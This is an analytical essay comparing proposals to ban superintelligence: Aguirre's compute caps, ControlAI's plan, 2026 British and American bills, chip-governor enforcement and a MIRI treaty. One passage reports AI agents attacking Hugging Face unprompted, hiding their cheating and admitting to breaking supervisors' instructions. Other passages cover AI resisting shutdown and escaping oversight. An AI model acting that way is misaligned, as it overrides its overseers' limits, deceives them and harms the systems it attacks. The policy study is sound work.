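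The plans disagree most sharply about the research agent. It has all three of Aguirre's strengths but only half the compute his cap allows, so a regulator could approve it under his plan. ControlAI would ban it for developing other AI, however good its safety case. If the same agent studied chemistry instead, ControlAI could license it, while its tier under Aguirre's plan would stay the same. ControlAI's result is better here, because an agent that develops AI could weaken Aguirre's cap by finding more efficient algorithms.

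The positions reverse for the largest model. It would use twice the compute that Aguirre's cap allows, so his plan bars developers from training it, even if it would turn out to be mediocre. ControlAI's brief sets no upper limit on compute, so a regulator could license the model. In practice the regulator would probably refuse for now, because nobody can yet write a robust safety case for such a model before training it. Once somebody can, ControlAI's regulator could approve the model, but Aguirre's plan would still forbid it until governments raised the cap.

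### Who could lift the bans

Aguirre's cap could end before anyone learns to control superintelligence. In his example rollout, the United States warns other countries that it may lift its initial pause if they refuse to take similar steps. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* likewise recommends a global prohibition through conditional agreements, so that no country restricts itself alone. Such conditions make joining less risky, but they may also let one country's refusal free the others from their commitments.

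Aguirre's international agency could later raise the cap if developers offered provable guarantees of safety. In Keep the Future Human, he says a guarantee should consist of the probability of an event and a reason to believe that figure.

The best reason to license a model would be a mathematical proof that it has some property, such as that a person can shut it down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will help them do the same for much more complex ones, perhaps including AI itself. Programmers would also have to agree on which properties to prove, which is easier for an off switch than for human control in general.

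If the agency raised the cap, models below the new limit would still be regulated. With a cap of 10^28 FLOP, for example, the largest model in the table would drop into whichever lower tier matched its abilities, and its developer would still need any approval that tier required.

The ban proposed by Miotti and colleagues would last at least 20 years, with no expiry date. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that setting a definite number forced him and his colleagues to check whether their measures would hold for that long. In Phase 1, an international laboratory called the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD) would take on some of the riskiest and potentially most useful research, under the kind of security that protects national secrets. Member countries would share the benefits once researchers had proved them safe.

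GUARD could do more advanced work than the limits on private companies would allow, but that doesn't mean it could build superintelligence. Miotti presents it as a way to stop countries from working alone and building superintelligence, by accident or on purpose. It is less clear whether GUARD could use AI to improve AI. If it could, the one laboratory permitted to do the most advanced research would also have the fastest route to superintelligence.

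Even in Phase 2, the aim is transformative AI and, in Miotti's words, "not super intelligence". Scientists would work out how much intelligence is too much, and developers would stay below that level by a safety margin, as engineers do with the load on a bridge. Better measurement would let developers work closer to the limit, but the ban would remain. Miotti says that superintelligence is too dangerous to develop until people know how to control it, which suggests that he would reconsider the ban if they learned how.

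A national regulator could also weaken ControlAI's ban without formally lifting it, if industry pressured the safety board into raising the test score that counts as surpassing human intelligence. Aguirre's cap would be harder to change quietly because it is a number set in a treaty.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* sets broader conditions. The Future of Life Institute published it in October 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Superintelligence ban*. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The accompanying text describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

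Scientific consensus is a looser standard than Aguirre's provable guarantees, because scientists can agree that something is safe without a proof. But it is harder for one company to meet, since the company has to convince a whole field rather than one regulator. The statement doesn't specify who would decide that a consensus existed, or which public would have to agree. A vote in the country that built the system would leave out most of the people the system affected.

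The demand for public support gives the ban a purpose beyond safety. Under Aguirre's agency, a good enough proof of safety could suffice to raise the cap, though he hopes for a global discussion first. Under the statement, superintelligence would remain illegal if people didn't want it, however safe it was. The accompanying text gives reasons they might not want it, including economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity. Proof that the system would obey its owners would not address those concerns.

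## How the British and American bills of 2026 define superintelligence

In September 2026, British and American legislators introduced bills that would make it a crime to build superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on September 8. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, released the text of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. Both bills define superintelligence by what an AI can do, with no compute threshold, and both forbid some of the steps towards it. The British bill defines a superintelligence as an AI that could overpower the state, while the American bill mostly compares an AI's abilities with people's.

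### The British definition

ControlAI wrote the British bill. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, with helping, and describes a national ban as a first step towards an international agreement. Sobel had called for a law against pursuing superintelligence nine months earlier, in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025).

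He introduced it as a private member's bill, without the government's backing. MPs often use such bills to draw attention to an issue, and few become law, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) explains. There are no reports of the bill reaching a later stage.

Parliament's version seems very close to ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a report on the bill by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes a definition that differs from the draft's by one word ("capability" for "capabilities"). Its account of the offences and of the duty to seek a treaty also matches the draft. The details below come from the draft, and Parliament's version may differ in places.

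The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom". The damage must come from its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't refer to the system's intelligence, so a court would not have to decide how clever it was or which people to compare it with. Those were the main difficulties with the ban in ControlAI's brief for legislators. The wording also fits Sobel's warning to Parliament, reported by Pinsent Masons, about "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

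But an AI could meet this definition without being superhuman at much. A system that could only hack might do serious damage by shutting down police communications. The definition also doesn't require autonomy, so a hacking tool that terrorists controlled could count as a superintelligence. ControlAI should have kept the word "autonomously" from an earlier proposal that Sobel backed, its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which covered only systems that could "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight and upend international stability.

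A developer could also argue over the word "can". An AI locked in a secure data centre can't damage anyone's security while it stays there, so the developer might claim that the contained system falls outside the definition. ControlAI's ban on escape raises the same question of whether to judge an AI alone or together with its surroundings.

The definition also makes intention harder to prove. The draft punishes people who intentionally engage in activities "designed to develop" a superintelligence. Some companies openly aim to build superintelligence, but they mean an extremely capable AI, not one that could defeat the British army, so their plans would be weaker evidence of intention under this definition than under the ordinary one. Prosecutors would probably rely on the other form of the offence, reckless disregard of the risk.

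### Precursors in the British bill

The draft sorts the precursors to superintelligence into resources, skills and accelerants. Compute is the only resource it names. The Home Secretary would designate large suppliers of compute, which would have to record who used it, how much they used and, as far as the supplier knew, for what purpose. Suppliers would also have to report suspected crimes. No amount of compute would be illegal in itself.

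It names four skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons or armed robots. A skill counts only if the AI can exercise it independently. The AI still counts as independent if a person's part is "nominal or perfunctory", or if the person only carries out the AI's directions.

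An AI could legally have these skills, but developers could not legally set out to improve them. Anyone whose work is "designed to produce a material improvement" in one of them would be facilitating the development of superintelligence, and would commit the same crime as someone building it.

The draft defines these skills very broadly. It could cover the AI agents that security companies train to break into their customers' systems so that the customers can repair the weaknesses. The money skill includes earning enough revenue to buy "services", which an AI running a small online shop might do. A court could avoid the most absurd results, because the draft also requires that people reasonably regard growth in the skill as a sign that superintelligence is getting closer. But until a court had ruled on this, the developer of the online shop's AI would be risking a life sentence.

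Many developers would improve these skills without meaning to, for instance by training a model to program better. The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions for these developers, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data and not rewarding a model for practising a listed skill. The precautions would also have to deal with abilities that carry over from one skill to another, as programming does to hacking. If a model improved materially at one of the listed skills, a court would presume there had been a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. A developer who had ignored a relevant precaution would then count as reckless unless there was evidence to the contrary.

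The only accelerant in the draft is automated AI research, including the design of AI chips. Intentionally working towards it would be a crime with the same penalties as building superintelligence. This is a clear improvement on ControlAI's earlier rule against AI improving AI, because it depends on who makes the decisions. Research is automated if an AI determines or materially influences its aims, designs or methods, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. An engineer could therefore legally ask a chatbot to write the code for an experiment she had designed.

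A company could evade this rule by having an employee approve whatever the AI proposed. For the four skills, the draft disregards people whose involvement is nominal, but its section on research has no such clause. ControlAI could close the loophole by adding the same clause to that section.

### Penalties and powers in Britain

A person who built, deployed or operated a superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the offence continued. A company that continued for a year could therefore pay about 15% of its annual turnover.

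Losing its equipment might cost it more. After a conviction, the court must confiscate everything relevant to the crime, including the model's weights, the code and the computing hardware, and order its destruction unless investigators need it as evidence. It makes sense to destroy the weights, but not a data centre full of chips that the government could use for something else.

The Home Secretary, or a public authority acting for the Home Secretary, could send inspectors into company premises to test an AI system. The inspectors could forbid the company from watching or recording the tests, which would make it harder to train a model to pass them. The Home Secretary could also suspend an activity after a suspected breach. If one of the four skills was approaching a dangerous level, an emergency direction could stop the work for up to six months at a time, even if the company had done nothing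 illegal.

The draft has no exemption for research or for the government, and good intentions are not a defence. An individual could escape conviction by showing that they had not intended to take part in the crime, could not reasonably have known about it, and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it. The Home Secretary would also have to set up a system for reporting accidents, so that developers would not hide them for fear of prosecution.

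Work done wholly abroad would remain legal. A training run in an American data centre could still count as British if a substantial part of the organisational work took place in Britain. This matters for Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

Read literally, the draft also sets no specific penalty for ignoring the prescribed precautions. Section 13(9) makes this a crime, but the section on penalties mistakenly refers to section 13(7), which covers the Home Secretary's duty to review the precautions. Parliament could easily correct this.

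### The American definition

Sanders and Casar published a short summary of their bill when they announced it on September 3. The summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone can easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". This second part is close to the British definition because it depends on the harm an AI could do rather than on how it compares with people.

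The sponsors seem to have raised the threshold before they introduced the bill. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human cognitive performance in "most domains or tasks". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) both describe AI that exceeds human cognition. These are paraphrases, but three reporters are unlikely to have left out "match" by chance, so the sponsors probably removed it. None of the three reports mentions easy modification either, though a short news report might well omit that even if it was still in the bill.

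The bill would also ban AI with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also reports a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six characteristics, and a company couldn't use one internally.

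The bill uses a compute threshold only for its temporary pause. According to Stan, it would immediately pause work on advanced AI, which the bill's official summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, companies building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

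The department, with advice from a board of experts, would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities throughout their life cycles. It would supervise the removal of them, including the ability to keep running despite shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

Intentional or reckless violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means a government dissolves a company or revokes its right to do business. Dissolution is a much stronger threat than the British fine, especially to a company whose investors expect superintelligence to make a fortune.

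The bill (S. 5493 in the Senate) is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027 and would then have to be reintroduced. Casar may start with a smaller bill. Reason reports that in November he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract some Republicans. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, but that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. Casar could instead use the larger bill's wording about automating or accelerating AI research, or borrow the more precise British definition.

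### What the bills take from the two plans

ControlAI wrote the British bill, but the bill leaves out much of *A Narrow Path*. It keeps the bans on superintelligence and on AI that improves AI, though it defines both differently. It doesn't ban unbounded AI, and it has no separate ban on escape, although breaking into computer systems is one of the four skills. It also drops the licences, so a company could train a model with 10^26 FLOP without asking permission, as long as it took the precautions and wasn't trying to build something illegal.

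The American bill looks more like ControlAI's original plan, with bans based on capability and a licensing system above 10^25 operations. That doesn't show that ControlAI influenced it, because the European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify its riskiest general-purpose models, and the sponsors could have taken the number from there. Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries, but doesn't report that it helped write the American bill.

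Neither bill adopts Aguirre's compute caps. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, responded to the first announcement of the American bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He suggested that Sanders and Casar borrow some of Aguirre's language in a revised proposal, which is some evidence that they hadn't already done so.

### Testing the American wording on current AI

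A leading public model of late 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, may or may not match human performance under the wording of September 3, depending on which humans it is compared with. Astra can write programs, translate and explain science better than most adults. Such models have a mixed record against skilled professionals, since METR found them strong at programming but weak at work that requires judgment. Astra would fail if it had to match the best expert in every field.

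The summary doesn't specify which of these standards applies. "A broad range" also doesn't mean most tasks, so programming, translation and school subjects might be enough. A prosecutor could reasonably have argued that this wording banned AI already on sale. The wording is also very close to Aguirre's test for a system strong in intelligence, which he would license rather than ban.

The clause about modification makes the wording broader still. If a model falls just short of the definition, but a programmer could make it qualify by giving it tools, more time to reason or a day of extra training, the unmodified model would also count as a superintelligence. Its legal status could even change while the model stayed the same, if a researcher discovered a better way to use it.

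Without such a clause, a company could release a slightly unfinished model and let customers complete it. The 1994 US federal ban on large magazines used similar language, and also covered magazines that people could readily convert to hold more than ten rounds. But a court can count how many rounds a magazine holds, whereas it would have no agreed way to tell whether a modified AI had reached human level.

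If the introduced bill requires AI to beat humans at most tasks, Astra has a much better defence, but the result would still depend on how a court counted tasks. If it divided programming into fifty tasks and treated scientific judgment as one, Astra would do very well. Marcus calls the proposal naive about the complexities of benchmarking and worries that authoritarians could manipulate the rules. The worry is reasonable, because officials could choose a test that a particular company would fail.

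The list of precursors would probably matter more in practice than the definition of superintelligence. Reason notes that the sponsors, when announcing the bill, said today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the list. Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw AI that frontier labs develop now.

It isn't quite certain that current models can automate AI research, since automating the "process" could mean doing all of it, and they still need people to direct them. The evidence on hacking is much stronger, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July without anyone telling them to. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that more than a thousand agents took part, tried to hide their cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors'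 instructions. Those models probably also showed that they could deceive humans.

### The British bill on the same AI

The British draft is more lenient than the American bill towards existing models but stricter about training their successors. Under the British draft, Astra would be legal to sell unless it could seriously damage national security by overcoming or evading the authorities. Current models are so good at hacking that this is hard to rule out, but prosecutors would need evidence of the danger. Under the American bill, they would need to show only the first precursor.

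OpenAI's next model would be the greater problem in Britain. The company would commit a crime if it deliberately trained the model to hack better, even to help customers find flaws in their software. If the model's hacking improved only as a side effect, the company would need to show that it had considered the risk and followed the precautions. The table compares how the two bills would apply to some ordinary activities in their respective countries.

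| Activity | British draft | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a current model that can hack | Legal unless the model meets the definition of superintelligence | Banned |
| Keeping a copy of that model on a home computer without running it | Legal | Banned |
| Training an agent specifically to hack better | A crime | Banned |
| Asking a chatbot to write code for an AI experiment that a person designed | Legal | Banned if the chatbot can automate or greatly accelerate AI research |
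| Training a mediocre model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Legal if the developer takes the precautions | Paused, then allowed with a charter and an approved plan |

The American ban on possession is especially severe for open-weight models, because it could apply to someone who downloaded one years before the law passed and never used it for anything harmful. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and a program that only reads medical scans would presumably remain legal. But the ban on precursors sets no minimum size, so even a small model would be illegal if it had any of the six traits.

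### Whether the crimes are clear enough

American courts can strike down a criminal law for being too vague. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a criminal law must be clear enough for ordinary people to know what it prohibits, and must not encourage arbitrary enforcement. The American bill is weak on both points. A developer would have difficulty knowing in advance whether a model exceeded "human" performance, and a government that disliked one company could pick a test that would class that company's model as superintelligent.

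The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence may be even harder to defend. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with "a serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate its risk, but nobody could say how to do that or how much risk was enough. A jury deciding whether some trait could lead to superintelligence would have to imagine a technology that nobody has built and an unknown path to it.

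The six listed traits partly solve this problem. A jury doesn't need a theory of superintelligence to decide whether a model can hack into a computer. A court that found the general phrase too vague might still be able to keep the list. Prosecutors would be wise to rely on the list from the start.

British judges can't strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can interpret unclear words narrowly, and the European Convention on Human Rights requires crimes to have a clear basis in law. The draft leaves them a lot to interpret, including "serious damage", "material improvement" and "substantial risk". Lawyers often use such phrases, but usually for dangers that courts have seen before. A judge deciding whether someone drove dangerously can compare the driving with thousands of earlier cases, but would have no earlier cases of superintelligence to use.

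*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* criticises definitions that cover any AI that might lead to human extinction. A law has to act before the harm occurs, so the lawyer recommends clear thresholds and strict liability for concrete precursors, with nuclear treaties as a model. The British definition is vulnerable to this criticism, because the best proof that an AI can neutralise the police would come only after it had done so. But neither bill depends entirely on its definition of superintelligence, because both would also let prosecutors act on precursors, as the lawyer recommends.

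Strict liability is harder to justify here. Prosecutors would not have to prove intention, but engineers who had taken every sensible precaution would go to prison. The British draft has a better arrangement, provided its faulty cross-reference is corrected. A company that had no reasonable excuse for failing to take precautions would pay a fine, while life sentences would require intention or recklessness.

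Casar defended mandatory rules by telling reporters that letting companies act on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry". Both bills leave many of the details to a regulator. A specialist regulator could make the law clearer by publishing tests and telling developers what score would be too high. In the British draft, precursor skills and accelerants rightly take legal effect only after the Home Secretary has specified them in regulations. The American department would first have to be created and staffed, and until then developers would have only the bill's wording to guide them.

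The Home Secretary could add skills to the British list by regulation, which is dangerous because improving those skills would then be a crime punishable by life imprisonment. Parliament would have to approve each addition, but it couldn't amend the regulations line by line as it can a bill.

### When the precursors stop tracking the danger

A clear rule can still ban the wrong things. An article on the Institute for Law & AI's page *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls this the "governance misspecification problem". The name comes from AI research, where a system given a badly specified goal may do something quite different from what its developer intended. Legislators can make the same mistake when they regulate something easy to identify instead of what worries them. The article's examples include compute thresholds and the term "frontier AI".

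The American pause relies on such a proxy. Like Aguirre's cap, its threshold would allow stronger models as algorithms improved. The ban on precursors would still cover any of those models that had one of the six traits.

The traits are proxies as well. A poker program deceives people whenever it bluffs, but nobody worries that it will become superintelligent. If the bill is worded as broadly as Roll Call describes, that program would be illegal. The British draft handles deception much better because it covers manipulation only if a reasonable person would foresee serious harm or a threat to public safety, health or national security, and it excludes expression that human rights law protects.

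The British draft's money-earning skill is a worse proxy. ControlAI presumably included it because an AI trying to escape human control could use money, but businesses also want AI agents that can earn it. As agents become more common, the rule would apply to a growing share of ordinary commerce. The Home Secretary must review the precautions at least every six months and keep them in proportion to the risk. These reviews would help developers who improve the skill by accident, but not those who do it on purpose, because the draft itself fixes the four skills.

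Sanders and Casar seem to have intended much of their bill's breadth. They cited the abilities of existing models as a reason to act, and Sanders told reporters that if AI leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Someone who believes this would not object to the bill banning current frontier models. The wording is still a problem, because a ban on "superintelligence" sounds like a ban on something that doesn't exist yet, and voters and legislators might support it without realising that it would also ban products in everyday use.

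The language from Aguirre that Marcus recommends avoids some of these problems. It would let development continue on narrow tools and on systems "significantly below the current frontier" in software development, hacking and autonomy. More powerful systems would need an independent authority's approval, which would require developers to demonstrate adequate control "with high assurance". A regulator could apply this rule by testing a new model against existing ones, without first defining human intelligence. But the rule would need a fixed date for the "current frontier", or each new model would raise the limit for the next. The rule is also a strict form of licensing, so Sanders and Casar would have to give up their permanent ban to adopt it.

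## Detecting and stopping banned development

A ban on superintelligence works only if somebody can find an illegal training run and stop it in time. In the appendixes to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre describes how governments could gradually develop this ability. The United States would start alone and later share control with an international agency.

### From an American request to an international agency

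The US government would begin by asking companies, on national security grounds, not to start any training run above the cap of 10^27 FLOP. The request would cover companies that are based in the United States, do business there, or use chips manufactured there. The last group is probably smaller than Aguirre intends because, as he notes elsewhere, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the vast majority of advanced AI chips. A request covering chips designed in the United States would apply to many more companies.

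A request is quick to make, but companies can refuse it, and foreign rivals would keep working. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that an American pause might last six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly by learning from the leader. Such a follower has less to learn as the gap closes, so the American lead could last somewhat longer than six months.

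Within about a year, the United States would also require companies to register every training run they expected to exceed 10^25 FLOP, and chipmakers to build controls into their hardware and software. Any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100 chips) would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. Each request for permission would include data on what the cluster was doing.

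A cluster running at just under 10^18 FLOP/s would take about 32 years to reach the cap of 10^27 FLOP, so Aguirre can ignore it at first. But if the agency had to lower the cap to 10^25 FLOP because algorithms improved, the same cluster could exceed the legal limit in about 116 days.

The United States, China and any other countries that make advanced chips would next negotiate an agreement to create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Members would impose chip rules at least as strict as America's and get technical help in return, while export controls would keep the best chips from countries that stayed out. At first, data centre operators would report their computation to their own government and the agency. Later the chips would report it directly to the agency, making it harder for an operator or a government to alter the figures.

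An agency enforcing a ban on superintelligence would need a better record than the IAEA has on nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built outside their treaty would be as dangerous as an all-out nuclear war.

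### How a governor could control a chip

The controls in Keep the Future Human depend on a secret cryptographic key inside each chip. The chip uses the key to sign its messages, so the governor can tell which chip sent them. Phones have similar security hardware, which lets owners lock a stolen phone remotely.

The governor checks a chip's location by sending the chip a message and timing its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip can't be more than 150 kilometres away. A slow connection can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. The governor can narrow down the chip's location by repeating the test from several stations.

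The governor could also limit which chips exchange data. Each chip would store a list of the chips it was allowed to connect to, and the hardware would block all other connections. Training a large model requires very fast connections among thousands of chips, so short lists would prevent large training runs but leave the chips usable for smaller jobs. Because a small group of chips can perform only a limited number of operations per second, the lists could also enforce Aguirre's limit on computing speed.

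Metering is the control that would stop an illegal run. The governor would license a chip for a fixed amount of computation, and the chip would shut down after using it unless new permission arrived. If the allowances were small, the governor could halt a run quickly by not renewing them. IBM and Intel already sell computing hardware with capacity or features that they unlock remotely for customers who pay.

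A training run could produce a cryptographic record of the code, data and amount of computation used, a method Aguirre calls attested training. Inspectors could compare this record with the developer's entry in the register.

By default, the governor would be the company that sold the chip, which for most AI chips means Nvidia. China would be unlikely to let an American company switch off its data centres. Aguirre proposes having several governors and requiring signatures from some minimum number of them. Requiring both the United States and China to sign would let either shut down the other's data centres over an unrelated dispute, while requiring only one signature would let each approve its own violations. It would probably be best to make the international agency a third governor and require any two signatures, though this would work only as long as both countries considered the agency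 neutral.

Aguirre says that the governor wouldn't need access to anyone's models or data, and that the public could inspect the monitoring software. He still expects objections over privacy. In a note, he concedes that government control over the use of computing power would look a lot like nationalising it, though he prefers that to nationalising the most powerful AI itself.

### Which controls exist today

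Location checks are the closest to general use. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be. It covers more than 100,000 chips, which is about the number of H100s that Aguirre's speed limit would allow in one AI system.

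Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia has given no start date, and that the research centre CSET says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Such checks could show that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China, but not that it has moved to an unregistered building across town.

The US Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on December 3 to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On the same day, Nvidia's chief executive acknowledged to senators that people are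 smuggling computers with the company's chips into China.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, but Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100 chips, and Nvidia's new requirement makes the association's position hard to defend. The association has a better case that worldwide deployment may be infeasible, since nobody has tried it.

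The Act is designed to catch smugglers, and it would do much less to enforce a ban on superintelligence. It wouldn't track chips that stay in the United States, where American labs could carry out a banned run. A chip's location also doesn't reveal what it is computing. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft bill avoids mandatory kill switches and leaves limits on chip performance to a later feasibility study. Aguirre's governor needs the power both to shut chips down and to limit their performance. Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to stop chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed, which is closer to the idea of a governor.

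Aguirre writes that today's AI chips already have the hardware for a first version of his controls. Scher and colleagues think the owners of current chips could probably get around remote monitoring. These views are compatible because the two plans start with different opponents: a first version might restrain an American company that fears prosecution, but a treaty has to restrain governments with their own engineers and intelligence services. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that controls able to withstand a government cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop. The estimate was already more than a year old, but they knew of no significant progress since and didn't shorten it. Fitting the controls to existing chips might then take another year or two.

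### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues would begin with human inspectors because they don't trust the chips yet. Their draft treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the limit Miotti chose in 2023. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to show its code and data to an international technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to approve the run in writing before it began. Companies could keep using models trained before the treaty, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

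Countries would have 120 days to put every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared and monitored facility. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so hardly any individuals owned that many. A large data centre could stay where it was, under the same owner, but the owner of a smaller cluster might have to move the chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

| | Keep the Future Human | Scher and colleagues |
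|---|---|---|
| Training ban | Above 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP |
| Duties below the ban | Registration above 10^25 FLOP | Advance approval above 10^22 FLOP |
| Clusters under supervision | From about 1,000 H100s | Above 16 H100s |
| Time for the largest unsupervised cluster to break the ban | About 32 years | About 2 years |
| Main response to better algorithms | Lower the cap | Restrict the research |

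The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, but the draft avoids the need for such a test by presuming that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would only have to measure the computation, and a developer couldn't escape by arguing about what the model would have been able to do.

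### Why the line is a thousand times lower

Aguirre set his cap above every model that existed when he wrote, so developers could keep building larger models until they reached it. Scher and colleagues set theirs slightly below models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP). They argue that nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and that a cap set too high could be disastrous. Experience suggested that models below their cap were safe, and the margin would leave some room for algorithms to improve before the treaty took effect.

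Scher and colleagues also want to stop development before anyone trains an AI that can do much of the work of AI research. Once such a model exists, inspectors have to police how people use it as well as what they train, which is far harder. In August 2025 they thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter. It matters more now, since METR thinks AI's own work probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A treaty signed today would probably need the more invasive controls on inference that they hoped to avoid.

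A low limit on the size of unsupervised clusters won't stay low enough if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep up, inspectors would have to lower the limit at the same rate, from 16 H100s to a single chip in about two and a half years. They would soon be monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it worked. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

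They would therefore restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, into training spread over many small sites, and into better AI chips. The technical body would allow some of this work under supervision and ban the rest. Nobody could fund, publish or teach the banned work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

Enforcing a ban on research would be harder than counting chips, because a researcher can have an idea anywhere. Scher and colleagues' plan relies on the fact that few people have the right skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Developers would be allowed to use only approved techniques in the supervised training runs, so an unfamiliar technique would be a sign that somebody had done forbidden research.

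The drawbacks are large, and Scher and colleagues admit most of them. People would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and an authoritarian government could abuse the power to track researchers. Scher and colleagues think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more, but that argument will persuade only readers who expect the race to succeed.

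Under the treaty, companies could keep selling their existing models but could do little further training on them. OpenAI, for example, could train GPT-6 Astra further with only about a ten-thousandth of the computation its original training used. Companies would have to train any new general model with far less computation than the original GPT-4 took, unless the technical body made an exception.

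The research limits might also fail in American courts. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even in private. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy violates free speech. A ban on publishing AI algorithms would raise the same question about a much larger body of work, most of which has peaceful uses.

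### What inspectors could verify, and when

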